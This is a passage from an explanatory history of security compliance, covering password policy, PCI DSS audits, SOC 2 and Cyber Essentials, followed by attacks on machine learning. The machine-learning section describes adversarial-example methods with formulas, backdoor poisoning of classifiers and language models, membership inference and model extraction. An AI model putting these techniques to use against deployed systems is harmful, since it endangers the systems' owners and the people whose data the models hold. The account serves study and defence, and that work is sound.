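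The entropy score failed a more direct test at the same conference. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used 32 million passwords that an attacker had stolen from RockYou, a maker of social network applications, and posted online. They took a sample of five million and tried its passwords, from most to least popular, on a separate million. For each policy, they made as many guesses as NIST's entropy score permitted and compared the share of passwords guessed with the share NIST accepted. The table shows the results for Level 1, the lowest grade.

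| Password policy | NIST entropy score | Guesses allowed | Failure rate NIST accepted | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 0.097% | 3.21% |
| At least 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 0.097% | 7.12% |
| At least 7 characters, with the 50,000 most common passwords banned | 22 bits | 4,096 | 0.097% | 0.848% |

The longer passwords did worse because their higher score allowed the attacker many more guesses. The ban on common passwords helped most, but the failure rate was still almost nine times what NIST accepted.

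The error came from treating all user-chosen passwords as equally likely. Many real users choose the same few passwords, so early guesses crack far more passwords than the formula predicts, and later guesses crack far fewer. Under a seven-character minimum with no ban list, the formula implies that 65,536 guesses should crack every password, but 50,000 guesses cracked only a little over a quarter of them. The score therefore overstated the security of popular passwords and understated that of unusual ones.

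Weir and colleagues also confirmed Burr's prediction about lazy compliance. Among passwords of at least seven characters that mixed digits with other characters, an attacker could crack 11 percent by adding "1" to the end of each guess. Their evidence was limited because none of the leaked passwords came from corporate logins, where people may take more care, and because RockYou had not enforced the policies, so the researchers imitated them by filtering the list.

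### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST was slow to respond. Its draft *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2009) weighed the drawbacks of strict rules, but NIST never finalised it and retired it in 2016. Britain's cybersecurity agency published new password advice in 2015. In June 2017 NIST issued a completely rewritten guideline that, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze, largely followed the British advice. Under the new guideline, systems "should not" require periodic password changes, but "shall" force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

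NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice into a prohibition: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." Verifiers are the systems that check passwords, and CSPs (credential service providers) are the organisations that issue and manage the accounts. The guidelines still require a forced change after a theft, and they now forbid composition rules as well. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

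NIST's appendix *Strength of Passwords* abandoned entropy estimates in favour of length. It gave the example of a user who wants "password" and types "Password1!" when a site demands a capital, a number and a symbol. Kelley (2012) had already found that passwords created under a policy requiring only length resisted guessing very well compared with the alternatives. NIST also noted that keystroke logging and phishing work equally well on complex and simple passwords.

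The ban on forced password changes goes further than the North Carolina experiment, which showed that such changes often fail to help. The evidence that they do harm comes mostly from other research, including studies in which frequent expiry led people to write passwords down or choose simpler ones. A reviewer of that research could reasonably have recommended against forced changes ("should not") without banning them.

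Companies that sell advice or products have already misreported the new text. Intercede, an authentication vendor, reports that NIST "strongly discourages" periodic expiry, which NIST now forbids. The accounting firm BNN, in *Updated Password Guidance from NIST*, reports that NIST "recommends" at least 15 characters. NIST requires at least 15 where the password is the only thing a user needs to log in, and at least eight where there is a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

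### Why the old rule survived

NIST's guideline governs logins to US government services, and other organisations can ignore it. The current payment card standard still calls for a new password every 90 days where a password is the only login factor, unless the company continuously assesses the risk of each account. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, stopped advising regular password changes in 2020. Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed German companies several times afterwards and reported at SOUPS 2023, a conference on usable security, that many still required them three years later.

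Some organisations kept requiring regular password changes because others did. When Lorrie Cranor became chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, she asked its social media staff why they were telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says*, they replied that it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days. The agency's chief information officer asked for research, and the most relevant study was the one from North Carolina, by then about six years old.

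Auditors have reason to like the 90-day expiry rule because they can confirm the setting from one screenshot, though it is only proxy evidence of security. To judge NIST's alternatives, they would have to ask whether the list of banned passwords is good enough, whether the limit on guesses works, and whether the company would notice a theft. Managers probably have an incentive to keep the rule too. If a company drops expiry and then suffers a break-in, someone will ask who made that decision, but hardly anyone investigates the weak passwords that the rule encouraged.

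### Where regular changes still make sense

Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, traced the familiar rules to past security concerns and questioned whether the rules stop real attacks. But Brand and Makey's worry about undetected theft remains. Schneier (2010), in *Changing Passwords*, distinguished attackers by their goals. A thief with a bank password will empty the account at once, so changing the password a month later does not help. Someone reading a company's internal files may want to keep access for a year, so Schneier still advised changing corporate passwords occasionally.

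The case for changing passwords regularly is strongest when nobody has to remember them. A program that logs in to a database can get a new random password from a password manager every week, so the edits that predicted new passwords from old ones in the North Carolina study would not work. Passwords that several employees share also need changing whenever one of them leaves.

A company that only deletes its expiry rule may also end up worse off, because NIST's ban on such rules comes with other requirements, including a list of forbidden passwords, limits on guessing and a forced change after a theft. A small firm that cannot detect a theft cannot meet the last requirement. For that firm, a yearly change could be a sensible stopgap, provided the computer picks the new password, as in 1985.

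## Payment card rules and the security audit industry, 2004–2026

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard, but a business that wants to take cards has to accept it. It still calls for a new password every 90 days. Visa led the programme that produced the first version in 2004, and two years later Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. US federal law does not require it, though a few states, including Nevada and Minnesota, refer to it in their laws.

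### How a shop proves that it complies

A shop receives the money from card sales through an "acquiring bank", which holds its account and collects payment from the customer's bank. To keep the account, the shop has to show the bank that it follows PCI DSS. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), the shop answers a self-assessment questionnaire, and every quarter an approved scanning vendor, a company on the Council's list, probes its servers over the internet. The vendor should fail any shop with a flaw that scores 4 or more on a ten-point severity scale, or that the standard requires shops to fix.

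The largest businesses also need a visit from a qualified security assessor, who inspects databases and network settings, interviews staff and writes a report on compliance. The card brands require this visit for businesses with more than six million transactions a year, and sometimes for those with more than one million. Most online shops are far smaller, so they need only the questionnaire and the scan.

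The PCI Security Standards Council writes the rules and approves the assessors, but it says it has no part in enforcement, which it leaves to the card brands (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa charges a shop's bank when the shop fails to comply, and the bank may not tell the shop that Visa imposed the charge on the shop. Banks generally recover the money through their own contracts with shops. According to *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), fines can run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and a company that loses card data may also have to pay for its customers' credit monitoring or stop taking cards. Visa may waive its charge if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was out of compliance before or during the breach.

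Full compliance is uncommon. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite figures from Verizon's regular payment security report showing that 43.4 percent of organisations were fully compliant in 2020, 32.4 percent in 2022 and 14.3 percent in 2023, when many were preparing for a new version of the standard. They blame weak enforcement, and point out that banks earn money from the shops whose compliance they are supposed to enforce. That conflict of interest is real, but their comparison with other regimes does little to show its effect. They had no compliance figures for the US health privacy law, so they multiplied the share of organisations fined by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one, which gave about 92 percent. Multiplying by 100,000 would have given between 12 and 27 percent from the same data.

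### Six scanners and a flawed shop

Rahaman and his co-authors tested the scans by building an online shop from software that real merchants use and planting 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and 26 of those were serious enough that the shop should not have passed until they were fixed. The researchers then ordered scans as ordinary customers from six companies, four approved by the Council and two not. After each scan they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

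| Scanner | Price | Council approval | Flaws found, of 29 | Found flaws it required the shop to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper company used the more expensive one's scanning system. All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, and even the strictest left seven of the 29 in place. None detected that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption, or found the two login forms that could have let an attacker send commands to the database. All six detected that the database accepted connections from the whole internet, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix, although the Council's guidelines call for automatic failure.

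Some of these failures were due to technical limits. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan, so the scanners were testing for the difficult flaws but failing to detect them. But passing a shop with an exposed database was a decision. Strict scanning also caused problems. Scanner 2 wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as a security flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

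In their abstract, Rahaman and colleagues write that none of the six scanners fully complied with the scanning guidelines. In their results, only five fell short, because scanner 2 required a fix for everything it found. The sample was small, since the Council had approved 97 vendors by then. The researchers kept the six anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish benchmark results, so a shopkeeper can't tell from the study which scanner to avoid.

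The researchers then ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one must-fix flaw on 86 percent of them. But the most common flaw, on 760 sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which only scanner 2 had treated as a reason to withhold a certificate. More dangerous flaws were rarer: 169 sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, 59 exposed a database port, and none had a default database password. The researchers assumed that the sites had passed a scan but could not check this.

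A scanner cannot see inside a shop's database, so it could not have found the remaining six planted flaws, such as card numbers stored in plain text. The bank relies on the merchant to report such flaws in a questionnaire. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and an outside scanner could verify the answers to 31. Rahaman and his co-authors found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully.

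The Council responded constructively when the researchers sent it their paper, and passed the results to the companies that run its approval tests. It said that it changes those tests to stop vendors from gaming them, and that it routinely warns vendors or removes them from its approved list after customers complain. But a shop that has just passed cheaply has little reason to complain.

### Three standards read line by line

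Better scanners would not help with mistakes in the standard itself. Stevens and his co-authors looked for these by assuming that an organisation followed every line perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, audited PCI DSS, the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax records, and one of the standards for the North American electric grid. At least three of them read each document independently, and they dropped any problem they could not agree on.

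The researchers found 148 problems: 81 in the tax rules, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid standard. PCI DSS relied on antivirus software alone to stop malware, and it set no deadline for fixing what a penetration test uncovered. Two of its clauses also gave companies a bad incentive. They told assessors to make extra checks only where a company had installed certain optional safeguards, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing them. The tax rules still required regular password changes, a practice the researchers listed as obsolete.

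The researchers then asked four outside experts about 49 of the problems. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, judged ten plausible and rejected three. These proportions do not carry over to the other 99 problems, because the researchers had chosen the riskiest first. The PCI DSS expert confirmed 18 of 20, but the grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine and thought seven plausible. He explained that companion documents covered many of the gaps. His role in writing the standards may have made him generous, but the objection is fair because the researchers had deliberately read each document alone.

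All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as checklists, which supports the decision to read them literally. One PCI DSS assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs and then assign one or two people full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

The researchers found no established channel for reporting a fault in a standard. They tried to reach the tax agency nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. The Council's working group was more receptive, and changed a provision in version 4 that had let a company pass with no security outside the part of its network that held card data. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same lead author, examines organisations that add their own safeguards to fill such gaps, so a compliant company may well be safer than the text requires.

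### Heartland Payment Systems

In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, a large American card payment processor, disclosed that intruders had planted software on its network to capture card numbers. Its president told Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, that an assessor had found the company compliant in April 2008. In an interview carried in SAP's *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009), Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said the audits "were of no value whatsoever" and that being told the company was secure had been a major problem.

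Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, told a security summit in March 2009 that "no compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach (Visa, 2009). She added that annual validation was a minimum and that compliance took continuous effort.

Carr and Richey could both be right, because an assessor sees a company only on particular days, and staff can open a hole in the network a week later. But Richey's statement is weak evidence that the standard works. Investigators at a breached company already know that someone got in, and they check the company against hundreds of controls, so they are likely to find one that failed. To learn whether compliance protects anyone, the same investigators would also have to examine companies that had not been breached. If Verizon's later figures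 are any guide, most of those would have failed too.

Lapses after the assessment can't explain every case. Two weeks after Richey's speech, Representative Yvette Clarke described the breach at the supermarket chain Hannaford at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its PCI certification the next day. Either the assessor missed a lapse or the standard did not cover the attack. Clarke thought the standard had some value, but she noted that compliance could cost the largest merchants $18 million a year and that many of them expected a secure system in return.

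Despite its clean assessment, Heartland incurred pretax costs of $128.9 million in 2009 from the intrusion, according to its annual report (Heartland Payment Systems). This included a settlement of up to $60 million for banks that had issued Visa cards, announced in Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010).

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

PCI DSS specifies what every shop must do, but the two documents that business customers most often request from a software supplier let the supplier decide much of what to do.

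For a SOC 2 report, a service company, such as a payroll provider, describes its system and the controls it has chosen. A licensed accounting firm then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed to meet criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add others, such as privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date. A "Type 2" report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests that found exceptions.

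ISO/IEC 27001 gives a company similar freedom. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls, and justifies leaving out any control on the standard's reference list. It must also audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body checks all this, normally issues a certificate for three years, and returns each year for a smaller audit.

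| | What the outsider concludes | What the document does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS report on compliance | The company met a fixed list of requirements when the assessor looked | That it still does |
| SOC 2 report | The company's description is fair and its chosen controls meet the criteria | That the controls would stop a given attack, or that they cover every product |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing security risk | That the remaining risk is low, or that any product is secure |

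A careful buyer can find these limits by reading the scope and exceptions in a SOC 2 report. But many buyers only want to know that a report exists, and the market has adapted to them. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the compliance company Scytale sent billboards and an LED truck through New York's technology week to warn startups that their next customer would ask for SOC 2. Compliance companies also sell speed, and *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a survey in which most managers thought quick programs were making companies less resilient, though a survey of opinion cannot show that they did.

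RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after its audits of Enron. It is a company's press release and so is poor evidence of a scandal, but the comparison is apt in one respect. The audited company chooses and pays its accountant, just as vendors chose and paid the laboratories that tested PIN terminals.

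### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figure

Britain's Cyber Essentials has the most encouraging numbers of any scheme of this kind. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It asks for a few basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. A higher level adds technical tests.

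*Cyber Essentials decade*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without the certificate. The data came from the insurer that provides the free cover accompanying certification. An earlier figure was 80 percent, based on a comparison with organisations that held the same policy but no certificate, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

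Comparing organisations with the same policy is better than comparing against all British businesses, but the groups still differ. Organisations that volunteer for a security certificate probably took more care beforehand. Those that buy cover on their own may do so because they feel exposed. Firms that received a free policy with their certificate may forget they have it or not bother to claim, in which case fewer claims would not mean fewer attacks. Selection bias is likely to be strong because so few organisations take part. The Record counted just over 31,000 certified organisations among more than five million eligible ones, or about 0.6 percent.

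Selection may not explain the whole reduction. A 92 percent reduction means that certified organisations claim at about one twelfth the rate of the others. If the certificate had no effect, its holders would already have been about one twelfth as likely to claim before they applied, or much less inclined to report a loss. Updating software closes the holes that common attacks use, so some real benefit is plausible. The insurer could reduce the uncertainty by comparing the same organisations' claims before and after certification, or by publishing the number of claims behind the percentage.

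The UK government's 2023 impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials relied partly on the opinions of certified organisations. Of these, 69 percent said they had become more competitive, and 80 percent agreed that certification could reduce the cost of a common attack. These organisations had paid for the certificate, and their answers measure satisfaction more than security. The *Cyber Essentials scheme* evaluation concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes.

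Official statements claimed more than the insurance data showed. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92 percent figure and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* places the figure above the words "More resilient". That page and the UK government's overview of the *Cyber Essentials scheme* also describe the organisations with fewer claims as having the "controls in place", although the insurer compared organisations with and without a certificate. The overview adds that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats", although it was originally meant to deal with the most common ones.

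### Why organisations keep buying audits

Sociologists had studied audits and compliance well before most of these schemes existed, and three of their accounts make different predictions about them.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits spread because they reassure people, whether or not they reveal much. Because quality is hard to observe, auditors check the organisation's systems for controlling it, and organisations change how they work to leave a trail that auditors can follow. He would expect a failure to damage the reputation of one company or auditor but not faith in auditing itself. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 closely match his description of auditing, and Visa's response to Heartland matches what he would expect after a failure. The card scans fit less well, because they probed real servers and no scanner passed the researchers'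 shop until its database no longer had its default password. If part of the Cyber Essentials effect remains after accounting for selection, that would also be evidence that the certificate is more than a ritual.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to vague laws against discrimination. They set up complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices, their personnel managers and lawyers presented these as compliance, and in time judges accepted them as evidence of it. Her theory predicts that where a rule is vague, the organisations subject to it will help decide what it means. A SOC 2 report, in which the company describes its own controls, comes close to this pattern. So does a 2018 Ohio law, though a government agency wrote the framework involved. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) explains that the law shields businesses from liability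 for data breaches if they have adopted appropriate controls such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. PCI DSS fits her theory less well, because the card brands wrote detailed rules for merchants, and at the 2009 hearing a congressman had to ask whether retailers had any part in the discussion.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that three pressures make organisations in the same field grow alike: demands from others they depend on, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and the shared training of professionals. A practice can spread through any of these without being effective. Imitation helps explain why the Federal Trade Commission's staff recommended the password changes that their own agency imposed. Dependence seems to matter most in this section's cases. A shop adopts PCI DSS because its bank insists, and a startup buys a SOC 2 report because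 a customer has asked for one. Officials praised Cyber Essentials for ten years, but most British organisations had no customer or bank that required it, and fewer than one in a hundred held the certificate. Pressure from a bank gets organisations to adopt the card standard more reliably than it gets them to put all the safeguards in place, since only a minority of those in Verizon's figures met the standard in full.

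## Attacks on machine learning and the first lists of them, 2013–2021

The schemes described so far deal with software that programmers wrote line by line, where a security flaw is usually at an identifiable place in the code. To make a machine-learning model, a training program adjusts up to millions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives the right answer on a large set of examples. An attacker may be able to make the finished model fail even if every line of code is correct. Researchers had written about such attacks since about 2004, but the results named in later rules mostly date from after 2013.

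### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a particular wrong answer. The search worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

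Some altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had not used to find them. The share varied widely, though the paper calls it "relatively large". On handwritten digits, images altered to fool one simple classifier fooled a nearly identical one 87 percent of the time. Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers fooled a larger network of the same kind only 6.6 percent of the time.

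Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method that needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each value in the image went up slightly, and "sign" keeps only whether that change is an increase or a decrease. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

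In the paper's famous example, the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change with ε = 0.007. This ε corresponds to the smallest possible step between the 256 levels that an ordinary digital image uses for each colour value, and people cannot see the difference.

These tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the sum by ε × m × n. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 150,528. With an illustrative m of 0.01, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated than one sum, behave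 enough like one for the attack to work.

The small changes were sometimes visible. The method made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of images of handwritten digits, but with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range between black and white. People can still read those digits easily, but can see that they have been altered.

The attacker also needs the gradient, which normally requires access to the model's parameters. Researchers call this white-box access. The developer has it, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published parameters. An outsider who can only send inputs and read the answers has black-box access, and has to estimate the gradient from many queries or build a substitute model and hope that images altered to fool it also fool the original.

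Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. The error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. However, they measured this with the same one-step attack used in training, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence works against attacks that take many steps.

According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), three follow-up studies had shown that 18 later defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. It classified over 90 percent of unaltered images correctly, but about 74 percent under a standard set of attacks that could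 change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

A model's robustness score is only as reliable as the strongest attack tried against it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers repeatedly reported new attacks that beat older ones, but tested them under different conditions, which made the comparisons too optimistic. In 2026 researchers were still working on the mathematics of models' vulnerability to these attacks, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

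### Poisoning, membership inference and extraction

Data poisoning requires some control over the training data or the training itself. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally on most signs but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, so a customer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the problem.

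Researchers long described poisoning by the share of training data an attacker controlled. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could create a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model something more dangerous.

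Membership inference reveals whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker needs the record and the model's confidence scores. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen, and Shokri and colleagues showed in 2017 how to exploit this. They trained imitation models on similar data to learn what confidence scores look like for records a model was trained on. They tested the attack on models they had trained on shopping records with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. When the attack flagged a record as part of the training data, it was typically right about 94 percent of the time for Google's model and 74 percent for Amazon's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Google model had memorised its training data and did far worse on new records. On some other data sets, where the models had not memorised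 their training data, the attack was barely better than guessing.

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by questioning it. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 on services from Amazon and BigML. The simplest case is a logistic regression, which turns n input values into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and reads p from the service, so each query gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the n weights and b, so n + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for the whole model, or 101 queries for a model with 100 inputs. The attack depends on the service returning precise probabilities. If it returns only a label, the attacker needs many more queries.

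Modern language models are far too large to copy this way, but an attacker can sometimes recover part of one. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues, with only ordinary customer access, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, though the rest of each model stayed secret.

### Whether real attackers work this way

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. A spammer writes an email from scratch. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate the change. Malware has to keep working, but it doesn't have to resemble an earlier program.

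The most common example in the research was an altered stop sign that would make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones. They objected that well over fifty papers used almost the same rules, and that many presented the results as security. They did not object to studying small changes to inputs for other reasons, such as understanding how models work.

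In 2022 Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry made a similar point in a paper titled *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders usually cannot see the model or query it freely. The absence of known cases suggests that simpler methods usually suffice, but it is limited evidence because a victim may never learn how an attacker chose an input.

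*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives the best reason to take these attacks seriously. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware detector. The researchers fooled Magika 90 percent of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file, which let them send malware through Gmail. They had Magika's gradients because Google had published the model, but they point out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the ones that work. Google has since deployed a stronger version, which a well-resourced attacker fooled 20 percent of the time by changing 50 bytes. Malware authors have an obvious motive for this attack, and the altered file doesn't need to look the same to a human.

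### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each one they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security.

All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts wrongly assumed that popular software libraries already protected their models.

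The main figure appears in two versions. The introduction states that 25 of the 28 organisations (89 percent) lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The detailed findings give 22 out of 25 (88 percent), leaving out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction may count those three as a "no". If they are treated as unknown, the study recorded a "no" from 79 percent of all 28 organisations.

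Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) used the higher count and called all 28 organisations "businesses", although some were governments and non-profits. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) says the study showed that most engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. This fairly reflects the figure on working knowledge, but it omits that the researchers left out startups and that most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

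The researchers also asked which single attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning, six named model stealing, two named adversarial examples, and none named altered physical objects such as road signs. (All the answers together add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) The researchers thought the fear of poisoning might come from the fame of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users taught it to make offensive remarks. They also noted that none of the organisations seemed to make cars or drones. Most of the people who answered knew little about the attacks, so their worries are poor evidence of which attacks were likely.

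### Three lists in one year

Organisations on both sides of the Atlantic began to publish lists of these attacks in 2020. In July, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own systems. Over 350 participants had taken part in a trial of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

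The trial version mentioned "data pollution", physical infrastructure and cyber-attacks. The final version used terms closer to the research: data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. The EU AI Act later adopted the first two. But the question on model inversion defines it as inferring the model's parameters, which is model extraction, while the list's glossary correctly defines it as inferring information about the training data. An organisation that followed the question could check for the wrong attack and leave its patients' or customers' data exposed.

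Another question, "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", has the same weakness as the buyer's questionnaire about prompt injection, since someone can truthfully answer yes without disclosing the result. The expert group stated that the list gave no guarantee that a system assessed with it was trustworthy. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, from an EU-funded project on data protection, turned questions from the trial version into statements with boxes to tick, such as "The controller assessed potential forms of attacks". Someone answering a question may explain what they did, but a completed checklist shows only which boxes were ticked.

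In December 2020 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. The report divides the life of an AI system into 12 phases, from defining a business goal to reviewing the results, and links threats to the phases and to the assets at risk, such as data, models and people. This helps a security team see that poisoning can happen during data collection, long before anyone tests a model. ENISA offered the report as a basis for later risk assessments and controls, and followed it in December 2021 with a report on securing machine-learning algorithms.

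The American list grew directly out of the interviews. Siva Kumar and colleagues had proposed adding attacks on machine learning to ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security analysts already used. ATT&CK is maintained by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that had helped with the Air Force's early security research. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which used ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Microsoft said that it and MITRE had checked that the listed attacks worked against real commercial systems. It also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30 percent of "AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Microsoft gave no count of the attacks, which makes the forecast hard to check.

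According to the lecturer Yee Wei Law, more organisations joined in 2021 and the matrix became MITRE ATLAS. By May 2026 it had grown to 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The table compares the names the four attacks have in the two lists.

| Attack | What the attacker had in the research | Security questions in the EU list | Name in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The model's parameters, or a similar model | Model evasion | Evade AI Model |
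| Data poisoning | Control over training or some of its data | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data |
| Membership inference | The record and the model's confidence scores | Not named | Infer Training Data Membership |
| Extraction | Precise answers to many chosen queries | Described, but called model inversion | Extract AI Model |

### What an ATLAS entry contains

ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. The MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file lists each technique's name, identifier, description and dates, the kinds of AI system it applies to, and a link to the matching ATT&CK entry if there is one.

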